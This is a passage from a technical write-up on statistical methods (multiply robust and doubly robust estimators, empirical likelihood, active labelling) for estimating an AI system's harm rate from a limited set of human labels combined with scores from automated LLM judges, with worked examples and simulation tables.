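
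Now suppose that all the outcome candidates are wrong and the first selection candidate is right, so that it equals π(X). Let p be its average, which is the overall share of outputs with labels. In a large sample, the matching conditions hold if ρ₁ = 1/p and every other ρ is zero. The expression in the denominator of the weights is then

1 + (π(X) − p)/p = π(X)/p

To check the conditions, divide each gₖ by this expression and average over all outputs, counting unlabelled ones as zero. Among outputs with the same X, a share π(X) have labels, so the division by π(X) cancels that share and leaves p times the average of gₖ. This is zero because gₖ measures distance from an average. Han's function has only one minimum, so the fitted values of ρ must converge to this solution. The weights therefore approach

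wᵢ = p/(nπ(Xᵢ)) ≈ 1/(Nπ(Xᵢ))

which are the weights of inverse probability weighting, and those give a consistent estimate whatever the labels look like. This half of the proof does depend on empirical likelihood. Its weights are reciprocals of a linear function of the candidates, so 1/π(X) is available as a weight only when π(X) is one of the candidates or a linear combination of them.

In the two-judge example, people labelled 10 of the 150 outputs that both judges flagged, 40 of the 150 that only A flagged, 40 of the 50 that only B flagged and 10 of the 650 others. These four labelling rates average 10% over all outputs. If the evaluator adds them as a selection candidate, only t = 0.15 satisfies all three conditions. The four groups then get 15%, 15%, 5% and 65% of the weight, which match their shares of the population. The estimate would be right in expectation even if both judges' flags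 were unrelated to harm.

### What extra candidates cost

Chan and Yam show that, in large samples, adding candidate models does not make the estimate noisier, whereas adding a predictor to a regression usually does. If the selection model and one of the outcome candidates are right, the estimator reaches the same efficiency bound as if the evaluator had known the right outcome model from the start. They call this an oracle property. Han and Wang prove a similar result for their estimator, which reaches the bound when one candidate of each kind is right, without the evaluator knowing which.

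Chan and Yam's estimator differs a little from Han and Wang's. It starts from the reciprocals of a single fitted selection model and adjusts them to match several outcome candidates. They tried three rules for making the adjustment, one of them empirical likelihood, and the results were very similar. One of their simulations has an outcome with a true mean of 210 that depends on four variables. The first outcome candidate uses one of the variables, the second uses two, the third uses three and the fourth uses all four, so only the fourth is right. With 1,000 observations and empirical likelihood, they found:

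| Candidates used | Bias, right selection model | Bias, wrong selection model | Standard deviation, wrong selection model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.02 | −1.13 | 1.94 |
| First two | 0.02 | −2.27 | 1.76 |
| First three | 0.03 | −0.56 | 1.41 |
| All four | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.13 |

Once the list includes the right model, the bias disappears even though the selection model is wrong. Keeping the three wrong candidates on the list does not change the standard deviation to two decimal places, since it is also 1.13 with the right model alone. But adding the second candidate to the first doubled the bias, so a longer list of wrong models can be worse than a short one. The guarantee applies only when the list includes a right model or a right combination.

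The theory also assumes that the number of candidates is fixed and much smaller than the number of observations. This assumption may not hold for an evaluator with 100 labels and a dozen judges.

### Chan's regression version

Chan (2013), in *A simple multiply robust estimator for missing response problem*, avoids the computational problems of empirical likelihood by using ordinary least squares. The evaluator fits a linear regression of the human labels on all the outcome candidates and on the reciprocals of all the selection candidates,

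Y ≈ β₀ + β₁m̂₁(X) + β₂m̂₂(X) + … + γ₁/π̂₁(X) + γ₂/π̂₂(X) + …

and then averages its predictions over all N outputs. This extends Bang and Robins's regression method, which has one candidate of each kind.

If an outcome candidate is right, its coefficient tends to 1 and the others tend to 0, so the predictions approach m(X). If a selection candidate is right, the guarantee holds for the same reason as in Bang and Robins's version. Because 1/π(X) is one of the predictors, the correction term is already zero.

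The regression estimate is also a weighted average of the labels, but its weights are a linear function of the predictors, whereas empirical likelihood weights are the reciprocal of one. This is why Chan includes 1/π̂(X) where Han and Wang match π̂(X). Linear weights can also be negative. In the two-judge example, regressing the labels on the two flags gives an expected estimate of 22%, but the ten labelled outputs that both judges flagged have a total weight of −15%. If a rater changed one of those ten labels from safe to harmful, the estimated harm rate would fall by 1.5 percentage points. The estimator is still consistent, but this would be hard to defend in a safety report, and with rare harms the estimate could drop below zero. Empirical likelihood weights are always positive, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 1.

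### Doubly robust estimators with combined models

Li, Gu and Liu (2020) show in *Demystifying a class of multiply robust estimators* that multiple robustness is the same kind of protection as double robustness, though the name suggests a stronger one. All the estimators described above are doubly robust estimators whose selection model and outcome model are each built from several candidates.

For Han and Wang's estimator, the combined selection model is

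π̃(X) = (n/N) × (1 + ρ₁g₁(X) + ρ₂g₂(X) + …)

The weights are then wᵢ = 1/(Nπ̃(Xᵢ)), so the estimator is inverse probability weighting with π̃ as the selection model. The combined outcome model m̃(X) can be any linear combination of the outcome candidates. The doubly robust formula adds the average of (1 − R/π̃(X)) × m̃(X) to the weighted estimate. The matching conditions make that average zero, so the two estimates are equal.

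The bias formula for doubly robust estimators therefore applies here too, with the combined models in place of single ones. In the two-judge example, when the weights match only the two flag rates, the combined selection model has large errors, and the estimate is correct only because the combined outcome model is right. The selection model implies that 36% of the outputs flagged by both judges have labels, when the true figure is 7%. For outputs that only B flagged, it implies 23%, when the true figure is 80%.

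Li and colleagues explain the result by noting that, under ignorable selection, the probability of the data splits into one factor for selection and one for the outcome. An evaluator therefore has only two things to model, however many candidate models there are for each. Ten judges, for example, give ten candidate estimates of the same function m(X).

### Mixing the candidates

If what matters is having good combined models, the evaluator can also build them in other ways. Li and colleagues use a procedure called mixing, which weights each candidate by how well it predicts data it was not fitted to:

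1. Split the data at random into two halves and fit every candidate to the first half.
2. Go through the second half one observation at a time. At each step, weight each candidate in proportion to the probability it gave to everything observed so far in that half.
3. Average each candidate's weights over all the steps, and use these averages to combine the candidates' predictions.
4. Put the combined selection model and the combined outcome model into the usual doubly robust formula.

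For selection models, the observations record whether each output has a label. For outcome models, the observations are the labels themselves, so only the labelled sample is used. If the outcome is continuous, the weights depend on squared errors instead of probabilities.

For example, suppose the second half has 50 labels, and judge A's model typically gives a probability of 0.8 to the label the human chose, while judge B's model gives 0.7. After all 50 labels, the odds in favour of A's model are (0.8/0.7)⁵⁰, or about 800 to 1. The weights averaged over the steps are less extreme because the two models start with equal weight, so B's model still gets about 11%.

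Li and colleagues prove that the resulting estimator is consistent if any one candidate converges to the truth. For the selection models, they bound the mean squared error of the mixture by a constant times that of the best candidate, plus 2 log(K)/n₂, where K is the number of candidates and n₂ is the number of observations in the second half. Going from 10 candidates to 100 only doubles the last term, because it grows with the logarithm of K. The proofs also allow machine learning candidates, whereas the theory for the earlier estimators assumes conventional models with a fixed set of parameters.

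Mixing is guaranteed to work only if one of the candidate models is right on its own, which is a drawback for an evaluator with several judges. In the example where flags from A and B add 30 and 20 percentage points, a model based on either judge alone is wrong. Matching both flag rates gives the right answer there, but mixing the two models is not guaranteed to. The evaluator would have to add a third candidate that uses both judges.

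Li and colleagues compared their estimator with Han and Wang's, Chan's, and Chan and Yam's in a simulation that Kang and Schafer had designed. The outcome depends on four normally distributed variables, and about half of the outcomes are missing. Right models use the four variables themselves, while wrong models use distorted versions of them, such as exp(X₁/2). The candidate selection models differ in the curve that links the variables to the probability of being observed, and an automatic procedure chooses which variables and interactions enter each model. Li and colleagues ran each of four scenarios 200 times with 200 observations and 200 times with 1,000:

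| Scenario | Right selection candidate? | Right outcome candidate? | Does the bias shrink with more data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

All four estimators followed the pattern the theory predicts. In almost every scenario, the mixing estimator had about the same bias and variance as the best of the other three. Chan's regression version did slightly worse than the others in some scenarios.

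The simulation is a favourable setting for these methods. The four variables explain 99.9% of the variance in the outcome, so a correct outcome model predicts almost perfectly, and half of the outcomes are observed. Harm labels, by contrast, are yes-or-no, harm is often rare, and only a small share of outputs are labelled. The simulation confirms the logic of the guarantee, but it is weak evidence of how precise these estimators would be for a harm rate.

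Li and colleagues describe double robustness as an extra opportunity rather than a panacea, and encourage researchers to learn more about how the data came to be missing. In preliminary tests, they found that selecting the best candidate model could beat combining all the candidate models when one was much better than the rest.

### Another meaning of "multiply robust"

Some papers use "multiply robust" for a different property. Estimating a harm rate involves two unknown functions, m(X) and π(X). Estimating some other quantities involves three or more, and an estimator may then stay consistent when certain subsets of the models are right. For example, Li and colleagues cite an estimator by Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser that models three parts of the data and needs two of the three models to be right.

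Wang and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Bounded, efficient and multiply robust estimation of average treatment effects*, study treatment effects when an unmeasured factor influences both who gets treated and how they fare. They use an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by changing who gets treated. Their estimator models five functions and is consistent if all the models in any one of three sets are right. One set has four models and the other two have two each. The estimator in *Multiply robust estimation of marginal structural models in observational studies* uses two pairs of models and needs one right model from each pair. One pair is for who receives treatment and how they fare, and the other is for when patients are observed.

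In these papers, "multiply" refers to the number of different functions being modelled, and the estimator needs more than one correct model. In Han and Wang's sense, it refers to the number of candidate models for the same two functions, and only one candidate has to be correct. Several judges that score the same outputs for harm are candidate models of one function, so Han and Wang's sense is the relevant one for harm rates.

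### When there are too many averages to match

When X contains hundreds or thousands of characteristics, no set of positive weights can match all their averages exactly. Xia and Qiu (2025), in *Multiply Robust Inference of Average Treatment Effects by High-dimensional Empirical Likelihood*, therefore require most of the averages to match only within a small tolerance. They then correct the remaining imbalance with an outcome regression that includes the fitted selection probabilities as extra predictors. Their confidence intervals have the right coverage in large samples if any of the selection models, a linear combination of them, or the outcome model is right.

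Xia and Qiu tested their method on simulated treatment effects with 500 observations and 1,000 characteristics. In the hardest setting, every method used a wrong outcome model. The five competing methods also used a wrong selection model, while Xia and Qiu's method had two candidate selection models, one of them right. Its 95% intervals covered the true effect 93% of the time, compared with 78.5% to 92% for the others, and its bias was 0.01, compared with about 0.2. The comparison shows the value of including a right candidate, but the competing methods were not given that candidate.

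Xia and Qiu also reanalysed data on 5,735 seriously ill patients, some of whom had received a heart catheter. Two earlier analyses, each using a single selection model, had estimated that the procedure lowered one-month survival by 5.3 and 5.5 percentage points. The patients came from five medical centres and two studies, which may have chosen whom to treat in different ways, but the dataset does not record each patient's centre or study. Xia and Qiu grouped similar patients together, fitted a separate selection model to each group, and estimated a drop of 2.2 points, with a margin of error of 2.6. The example shows that the choice of selection models can change a conclusion, but it does not show that the new estimate is better, because the true effect is unknown.

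This method allows many selection models but only one outcome model. It would suit an evaluator who has pooled labels from several review teams that chose items in different, unrecorded ways. An evaluator who knows the sampling rule but has several judges needs to consider many outcome models instead. The versions by Han and Wang, Chan, and Chan and Yam fit that case better because each accepts a list of outcome models.

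## When does an automated judge count as a right model?

A multiply robust estimator needs one right candidate, and an evaluator with several judges will naturally think of the judges themselves as the candidates. A judge is right if its score J equals m(X), the expected human label given X, for every X that occurs. Because the matching conditions absorb any linear adjustment, it is enough that some constants a and b give

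m(X) = a + b × J

A judge can agree with people almost all the time and fail this test, and a judge that is often unsure can pass it.

### An accurate judge that is wrong, and a vague one that is right

Suppose a system produced 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are role-play and the rest are ordinary answers. Staff labelled 400 of the outputs. They chose at random within each kind but sampled role-play at a higher rate, and they kept no record of the sampling rates.

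| | All outputs | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful labels (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 9,000 | 360 | 200 | 8 |
| Role-play | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 860 | 400 | 108 |

Judge A matches the human label on every ordinary answer but labels every role-play answer safe, so it is 95% accurate. Judge B gives every ordinary answer a score of 0.04 and every role-play answer 0.5. With a cutoff at or just above 0.5, B's verdicts would be 91.4% accurate.

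The evaluator has no right selection model here, so the estimate depends on the outcome candidate. Weights that match A's flag rate give 3.6% of the weight to the labelled outputs that A flagged, all of which are harmful. The other 392 labelled outputs get 96.4%, and 100 of them are harmful. The resulting estimate is 28.2%, which is further from the true rate of 8.6% than the plain average of the labels, 27%. Weights that match B's average score give role-play its true 10% share, and the estimate is 8.6%.

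Judge A does not count as a right model because all its errors are on role-play, the kind of output that staff preferred to label. Among the outputs A passes, none of the ordinary answers are harmful, but half of the role-play is. A linear adjustment of A's flag gives all these outputs the same value, so it cannot match both figures. Judge B does count as a right model because its scores equal the harmful share within each kind of output, and staff's choice of what to label depended only on the kind.

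Agreement statistics average over such differences. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, cites a study of empathic communication in which the weighted kappa between experts and a language model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. Kim also points out that an evaluator who puts a judge's rating directly into the doubly robust formula implicitly assumes that the expected human rating equals the judge's rating.

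That assumption can fail badly even when a judge ranks outputs sensibly. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge configurations with workers who had rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Every configuration ordered the responses better than chance, but their estimates of the share of acceptable responses ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% from the workers' ratings. One judge's average score differed from the workers' by only 0.12 points on a nine-point scale, but its scores bunched near the cutoff for "acceptable", and its estimate of the share was 17.3 percentage points too high.

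Recalibration removed most of the bias in the judges' average scores, but it could not make the judges right in general. It made one linear adjustment for the whole dataset, which cannot correct a judge that is too harsh on one task and too lenient on another. Lyu and Thompson show that shifting and stretching the scores separately for each task can produce any set of task averages without changing the rankings within any task.

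### What X contains

Whether a judge is a right model depends on what the evaluator puts into X. Judge B was right when X was only the kind of output. If X also included A's verdict, B would be wrong, because that verdict separates the harmful ordinary answers from the safe ones and B scores them all 0.04.

At one extreme, X is the full text of the conversation. If raters always agree, the text determines the label, so m(X) is 0 or 1 for every output. A yes-or-no judge that makes any errors is then a wrong model, unless it errs on every output, in which case a linear adjustment would reverse its answers. A linear combination of judges would be right only if it reproduced every label exactly. An evaluator with a right judge would not need human labels, so a guarantee that requires one right judge has no practical use here.

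At the other extreme, X contains only the judges' scores. Then m(X) is the share of harmful outputs among those with the same pattern of scores, which the evaluator can estimate from the human labels. With yes-or-no judges, the evaluator can make a table of the average label for each pattern. This table is a right model however bad the judges are, because it makes no assumption about how their flags relate to harm.

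Shrinking X to those scores makes a right model easier to find, but selection must then be ignorable given those scores alone. In the role-play example, let X be only A's flag. The true table then has two cells, with harm rates of 100% for flagged outputs and 5.2% (500 of 9,640) for unflagged ones. But staff favoured role-play when choosing outputs to label, so 25.5% of the labelled unflagged outputs are harmful. The estimate is again 28.2%, so shrinking X has not removed the bias. The error now counts as a failure of ignorable selection, whereas it would count as a wrong outcome model if X included the kind of output.

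Li and colleagues note that ignorability requires the analyst to collect all the relevant characteristics. For an evaluator, these are the characteristics that both influenced which outputs staff chose to label and predict harm. The scores alone suffice if staff chose outputs at random or by a rule that used only the scores, such as sending raters a random tenth of the outputs on which the judges disagree. If staff also looked at the topic or the product, X has to include those too.

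### How quickly the cells run out of labels

The table of cells also becomes impractical as judges are added. Three yes-or-no judges make 8 cells, so 500 labels average about 62 per cell. Ten judges make 1,024 cells, so at least 524 will have no label.

The averages are also misleading because most outputs fall into a few cells. A cell that holds 0.2% of outputs has a 37% chance of receiving none of 500 random labels. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, eight evaluators make 256 possible cells. The outputs on which all eight agreed fall into just two of these, and the 112 on which they split, including most of the harmful ones, fall among the other 254.

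A single graded score causes the same difficulty. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the prevalence of a content category within ranges of a model's score. Most scores are low, so a sample of 10,000 items would have fewer than 200 in each of the higher ranges. To compensate, Pinterest samples high-scoring items at a higher rate.

An evaluator can reduce the number of cells by making assumptions. Counting the flags from ten judges gives 11 cells, but treats the judges as interchangeable. A linear model needs 11 coefficients, but assumes that a flag from one judge adds the same amount to the predicted harm whatever the other judges have flagged. Unlike the full table, either model can be wrong.

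### Being right on average within each kind of output

The estimate can be correct even when the outcome model is wrong about individual outputs. In the bias formula for the doubly robust estimator, the factor π(X)/π̂(X) − 1 multiplies the outcome model's error. If the evaluator assumes a constant labelling rate and the true rate varies only between kinds of output, that factor is the same for every output of one kind. The estimate is then correct as long as the outcome model's errors average zero within each kind.

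Judge A is easy to repair in this sense. Its average error is zero for ordinary answers and 0.5 for role-play, so the evaluator can learn the error from the labels and add 0.5 to each role-play score. The corrected scores average 3.6% + 5% = 8.6%. Given the full text, each corrected role-play score is still off by 0.5, but these errors cancel in the average.

Computer scientists call a predictor multi-accurate if its average error is zero under every weighting in a chosen class. *HappyMap* (2023) cites a result that such a predictor estimates averages in a new population about as well as the best selection weights in the class would. Multicalibration is stricter and requires zero average error under every weighting at each level of the predicted score. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) cites evidence that multicalibrated predictors match standard reweighting methods and often outperform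 them, both overall and within subgroups.

An evaluator can therefore check whether a judge is right on average within each group of outputs that staff might have labelled at a different rate, which is more practical than checking whether it is right about every output. The evaluator has to name those groups and have labels in each. If staff were more likely to label some outputs for a reason nobody recorded, such as finding them alarming, the correction won't account for it.

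### When raters disagree

The argument about the full text assumed that raters always agree. When they don't, let Y be the label from a rater drawn at random from a stated pool, so that m(X) is the share of that pool who would call the output harmful. If 30% of the pool would call a response harmful, m(X) is 0.3, even though X includes its full text. A graded judge can therefore be a right model without predicting each label, provided its scores track these shares.

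One label per output is enough because the estimator only needs labels to equal m(X) on average. But how raters are assigned matters. If the strictest raters label all the role-play outputs, those labels reflect their views instead of the pool's.

Taking a majority vote among raters changes the quantity being estimated. If every output would strike 20% of raters as harmful, single labels give a harm rate of 20%, but majority votes of three raters give 10.4%, so a judge can't be a right model for both definitions of harm.

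The share of judges that flag an output may be a poor estimate of the share of people who would. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared the combined votes of 32 models with human answers on three sets of language-inference questions, where many people had labelled each item. The votes matched the distribution of human answers only about as well as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly drawn human labels would. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the judges share errors that averaging does not remove. The questions were not about harm, but the result is a good reason to recalibrate a vote share against human labels before treating it as m(X).

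The pool of raters may also differ from the people whose judgement matters. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, include rater characteristics such as age in X alongside the content. They assume that people in the two groups who share the same recorded characteristics would, on average, rate the same content alike. The evaluator can then reweight one group to represent the other, but the reweighting corrects only for recorded differences.

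### When the human labels are wrong

Some label errors are factual mistakes rather than differences of opinion, as when a rater misses malicious code or believes a fabricated claim. A judge then counts as right if it predicts the faulty label, and the estimator converges to the rate at which these raters label outputs "harmful", which can differ from the true harm rate.

When harms are rare, a few false alarms are enough to distort the measured rate. If raters catch 80% of harms and wrongly flag 2% of safe outputs, they will measure a true rate of 5% as 5.9%, and a true rate of 1% as 2.8%. More labels of the same quality would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias.

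*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human raters make mistakes, a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the raters instead of with the truth. An evaluator who knows the raters' own error rates can correct for them, provided that the judge's and the raters' errors are independent once the truth is known. This condition fails if they tend to make the same mistakes. For example, when a judge and a rater both accept the same fabricated claim, the judge looks more accurate than it is. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) relaxes the condition by allowing shared causes of error, as long as the recorded characteristics capture them.

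### How a judge differs from a fitted model

In Han and Wang's theory, a candidate is a family of curves with unknown parameters. It is right if some parameter values give m(X), and the estimates then approach those values as labels accumulate. A judge's developer set its weights, and the evaluator usually wrote its prompt, before anyone labelled the outputs. More labels let the evaluator measure the judge's errors more precisely, but they reduce those errors only if the evaluator recalibrates the judge by fitting its scores to the labels.

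One advantage of a fixed judge is that it cannot overfit. An evaluator loses this advantage by rewriting the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the human labels and then using the same labels for the correction.

Judges' errors can also change with the system they score, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds. To check for this, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes recalibrating the judge on one system, collecting a few labels from each new system, and testing whether the average residual there is zero. In an experiment with 4,961 prompts and five systems, the recalibrated scores carried over from the base system to three others but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose labels averaged 0.31 below the predictions. The reference labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment shows that the check can detect a failure, but not how often judges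 fail against human raters.

Landesberg and Narayan also state that a score would be safe to reuse everywhere if, once the score is known, nothing else about the prompt or response helps predict the label. Judge A violates this condition. Overall, 5.2% of the outputs it passes are harmful, but 50% of the role-play outputs it passes are harmful.

### Judges as rivals or as inputs

An evaluator can give each judge its own outcome model and enter these models as separate candidates, or fit one model that predicts the human label from all the judges' scores. The first approach requires few parameters and works if one judge, or a linear combination of the judges, is right.

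When X contains every judge's score, a model based on judge A alone is right only if the other judges add nothing to A's prediction. Each informative judge the evaluator adds therefore makes it less likely that a model based on any single judge is right. Linear combinations of the scores help only when the judges' contributions are additive.

The earlier two-judge example, in which 15% of the outputs were flagged by both judges, shows what happens when they don't. Suppose 80% of the outputs flagged by both judges are harmful, and 5% of all other outputs are. The true rate is then 16.3%, but the empirical likelihood weights that match each judge's flag rate give outputs flagged by both only 2.8% of the weight, so the estimate is 7.1%. A fitted model with a separate term for "both flagged" would give 16.3% in expectation.

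The inputs to a model of harm can include scores that weren't meant to predict the label. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* asks judges about six safety-related criteria, since responses may differ in whether they refuse, help or give enough warnings. A score for warnings would be a poor model of harm on its own but could be a useful input to one.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) gives some evidence for keeping weak judges as inputs. On four benchmarks where judges choose the better of two answers, a calibrated model that used only the five most accurate judges had a prediction loss 19% to 123% higher than one that used every judge. Under Li's idealised model, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the fitted model reverses its vote. But these tasks were much easier than predicting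 contested harm labels. With all the judges, the loss was so low that the model typically gave the correct answer a probability of 98% or more.

Fitting a model requires labels, so an evaluator with few labels may prefer a simple combination of judges. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends that researchers with limited resources use an ensemble of open-weight language models, corrected with a small human-labelled set. Researchers with a larger labelled set can train a dedicated classifier, and one such classifier, RoBERTa, gave the most consistently precise results in the paper's tests.

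The evaluator can also combine the two approaches by fitting several models that each use all the judges, such as a linear model, a count of flags and a decision tree, and using those models as the candidates. The guarantee then holds if at least one of these models is right, which is more plausible than one of the judges being right on its own.

### Has anyone tried the direct combination?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to use automated judges as competing candidate models in the estimators of Han and Wang, Chan, or Chan and Yam, whether to measure harm or anything else. Recent work on multiple robustness, such as *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025), still uses conventional statistical models as candidates.

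The closest relative is by Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. As each item arrives, their method uses the scores of K judges to set the probability π that a person will label it. It then applies empirical likelihood with the condition

Σ pᵢ (Rᵢ/πᵢ − 1) hᵢ = 0

where pᵢ is the weight on item i and hᵢ is a list of predictions. This is a version of Han and Wang's matching condition, since it balances the predictions for labelled items against those for all items. The list h can hold each judge's raw score, which would make the judges rivals. In the version that Gao and colleagues tested, it holds a constant and one prediction fitted to earlier labels, so the judges are inputs.

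The method sets π itself, so the estimate is consistent even if every judge is wrong. Wrong judges only increase the variance. For a fixed labelling rule, Gao and colleagues show that N times the variance exceeds the efficiency bound by

min over b of E[ ((1 − π)/π) × (m − θ − b·h)² ]

This term measures how far m is from the nearest linear combination of the predictions, and is zero when some combination is right. On comparisons of chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 percentage points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The other two datasets concerned political leaning and misinformation, and none of the three measured the harm rate of an AI system.

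*Empirical Likelihood Meets Prediction-Powered Inference* (2025) also combines empirical likelihood with machine predictions, but it takes the labelled sample as given and does not choose which items people label. Guerdan and colleagues allow for an unknown labelling rule, but they use one fitted outcome model with the judge's rating as an input, so their estimator is doubly robust. The case with several candidate judges and an unknown labelling rule is untested. In that case, the estimate would depend on at least one candidate being right.

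## If the human labels are drawn at random, what do the judges contribute?

An evaluator who uses a random number generator to choose which outputs humans label sets the labelling probabilities π(X), so the selection model is correct by design. As with PPI, the estimate is then consistent however bad the judges are, and the judges affect only its precision.

The "any one right" guarantee adds nothing to correctness in this case. Han and Wang's estimator needs one right candidate, and the known probabilities always supply it. The estimate is therefore consistent no matter how many judges are on the list of candidates or how good they are.

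The probabilities can differ between outputs, as long as each is above zero and the evaluator records it. People must also label every selected output. If raters skip the most disturbing ones, the true chance of a label is lower than the recorded chance for the outputs that matter most, and the protection no longer holds.

### How many human labels can a judge replace?

The gain in precision depends on R², the share of the variance in human labels that the judges' scores explain. Kim turns this into a sample-size formula. Suppose n* random labels would be precise enough without a judge. If a judge scores N outputs and people label n of them at random, the precision is the same when

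1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − R²)]

The 1 inside the brackets is the variance that would remain if people labelled all N outputs. The other term is the penalty for predicting most of the labels instead. Solving for n gives

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²)

In Kim's example, an investigator needs the precision that 200 human ratings would give and has a judge with R² = 0.70. With 2,000 judge ratings, 65 human ratings are enough.

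As the judge scores more outputs, n falls towards a floor of n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 in this example. If n* is 100 and R² is 0.8, doubling the judge's ratings from 200 to 400 cuts the human ratings needed from 33 to 25. If R² is 0.1, the same doubling cuts them only from 95 to 92. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives similar formulas for PPI, which reduce to the classical sample-size formulas when the predictions are uninformative, and provides an R package for them.

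The weak point is that the evaluator must estimate R² before collecting most of the labels. Kim warns that a small or unrepresentative pilot study can overstate R², which leaves the main study with too few human ratings. If R² in the example were 0.50, the 65 human and 2,000 judge ratings would give an estimate only as precise as one from about 126 human ratings, instead of 200.

R² can also be very low. In Lyu and Thompson's study of occupational tasks, the best judge configuration reached 0.085, so even an unlimited number of judge ratings could replace at most 8.5% of the human ones. When they corrected the judges with a labelled subset, coverage was 92% to 98%, so using weak judges did little harm to validity. But the estimates typically varied as much as those from the human ratings alone, and the intervals were wider at every budget they tried.

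### Several judges with known labelling probabilities

Gao and colleagues use several judges' scores to set the labelling probabilities, and their method has the same protection. Each probability can depend on earlier labels but not on the item's own label, because nobody has seen it yet. The proof therefore holds without assuming that the judges are unbiased, calibrated or independent of one another.

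Empirical likelihood accounts for any linear adjustment to a judge's scores, so scores that are all too high by a constant, or too spread out, don't make the estimate worse in large samples. The resulting intervals are also valid at every point in the study, so an evaluator can monitor the interval and stop labelling once it is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval loses its guarantee if it is monitored this way.

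Gao and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 10,000 items with three judges and a labelling budget of 20%. They then damaged the judges in three ways:

- **Bias.** They shifted every judge's score upwards by 1.5 on the log-odds scale, which turns a score of 50% into 82%.
- **Correlated errors.** They raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82.
- **Joint failure.** On about 8% of items, they reversed how all three judges responded to a hidden factor that drives the human label.

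Coverage stayed above 95% in all three tests, and the method still needed fewer labels than any competing method. The third test is the most relevant to harm because a new style of attack could cause every judge to make the same mistake.

The saving on real data mentioned earlier, about 870 labels instead of 1,100, came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. The quantity being estimated was how often one language model's choice matched the human's, which was about 62% of the time. The true averages in all of Gao and colleagues' tests were between 50% and 62%, so their results provide little evidence about an outcome that occurs once in a hundred outputs.

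### Why a good judge predicts rare harms poorly

Consider a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful outputs, and a specificity of 0.95, meaning that it passes 95% of safe ones. For a yes-or-no judge,

R² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² × θ(1 − θ) / (q(1 − q))

where q is the share of outputs that the judge flags. When 20% of outputs are harmful, R² is about 0.67. When 1% are, it is about 0.13, although the judge has not changed.

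The reason is that false flags far outnumber true ones. Out of 100,000 outputs with a 1% harm rate, the judge flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 4,950 of the 99,000 safe ones. Only about 15% of the flagged outputs are harmful, so a flag alone doesn't establish that a particular output is harmful.

The table gives the standard error of the estimated harm rate, in percentage points, with 500 human labels and a very large number of scored outputs. "Judge as predictor" means a recalibrated judge with labels drawn uniformly at random. In the last column, the judge also influences which outputs people label.

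| Harm rate | R² | Labels alone | Judge as predictor | Judge also guides labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 1.79 | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Using the judge as a predictor gives most of the possible gain when the harm rate is 20%, but barely helps when it is 1%. At 1%, by Kim's formula, matching the precision of 500 random labels alone would still take at least 435 labels with the judge. Skipping the recalibration would be much worse, since PPI with the judge's raw flags has a standard error of 0.98 points at this rate, more than twice that of the labels alone.

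An R² measured on a red-teaming set is therefore a poor estimate of the R² on ordinary traffic. An evaluator who found 0.67 on a set with 20% harmful outputs might collect 163 labels for a production study and expect the precision of 500 labels alone. At a harm rate of 1%, they would get the precision of about 190.

### Letting the judge decide where the labels go

When the harm rate is 1%, a random sample of 500 outputs contains about 471 that the judge did not flag, and only about one in a thousand of those is harmful. Most of the labelling effort goes into confirming that safe outputs are safe. The evaluator can do better by labelling flagged outputs at a higher rate and weighting each label by 1/π(X).

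The best rate follows from the estimator's variance. The only part that depends on the labelling rule is the average of Var(Y | X)/π(X). Raising π(X) slightly for one kind of output reduces this term in proportion to Var(Y | X)/π(X)². At the best allocation that saving is the same for every kind of output, since otherwise moving a few labels from one kind to another would lower the variance. It follows that

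π(X) ∝ √Var(Y | X)

so an output's chance of being labelled should be proportional to the standard deviation of the human label among outputs like it. Survey statisticians call this Neyman allocation. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, built a general method on the same idea. They label each item with a probability proportional to the model's expected error and put the result into the doubly robust formula. For a yes-or-no label to which the model gives probability p, their measure of expected error is 2 × min(p, 1 − p), which is highest when the model is undecided.

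In the example, 15.4% of flagged outputs are harmful, so the standard deviation of their labels is √(0.154 × 0.846) = 0.361. For unflagged outputs, 0.106% of which are harmful, it is 0.033. A flagged output should therefore be about eleven times as likely to receive a label. Flagged outputs make up only 5.85% of the total, so they end up with 41% of the labels:

| | Outputs | Harmful | Labels | Outputs that each label represents |
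|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,850 | 900 | 204 | 29 |
| Not flagged | 94,150 | 100 | 296 | 318 |
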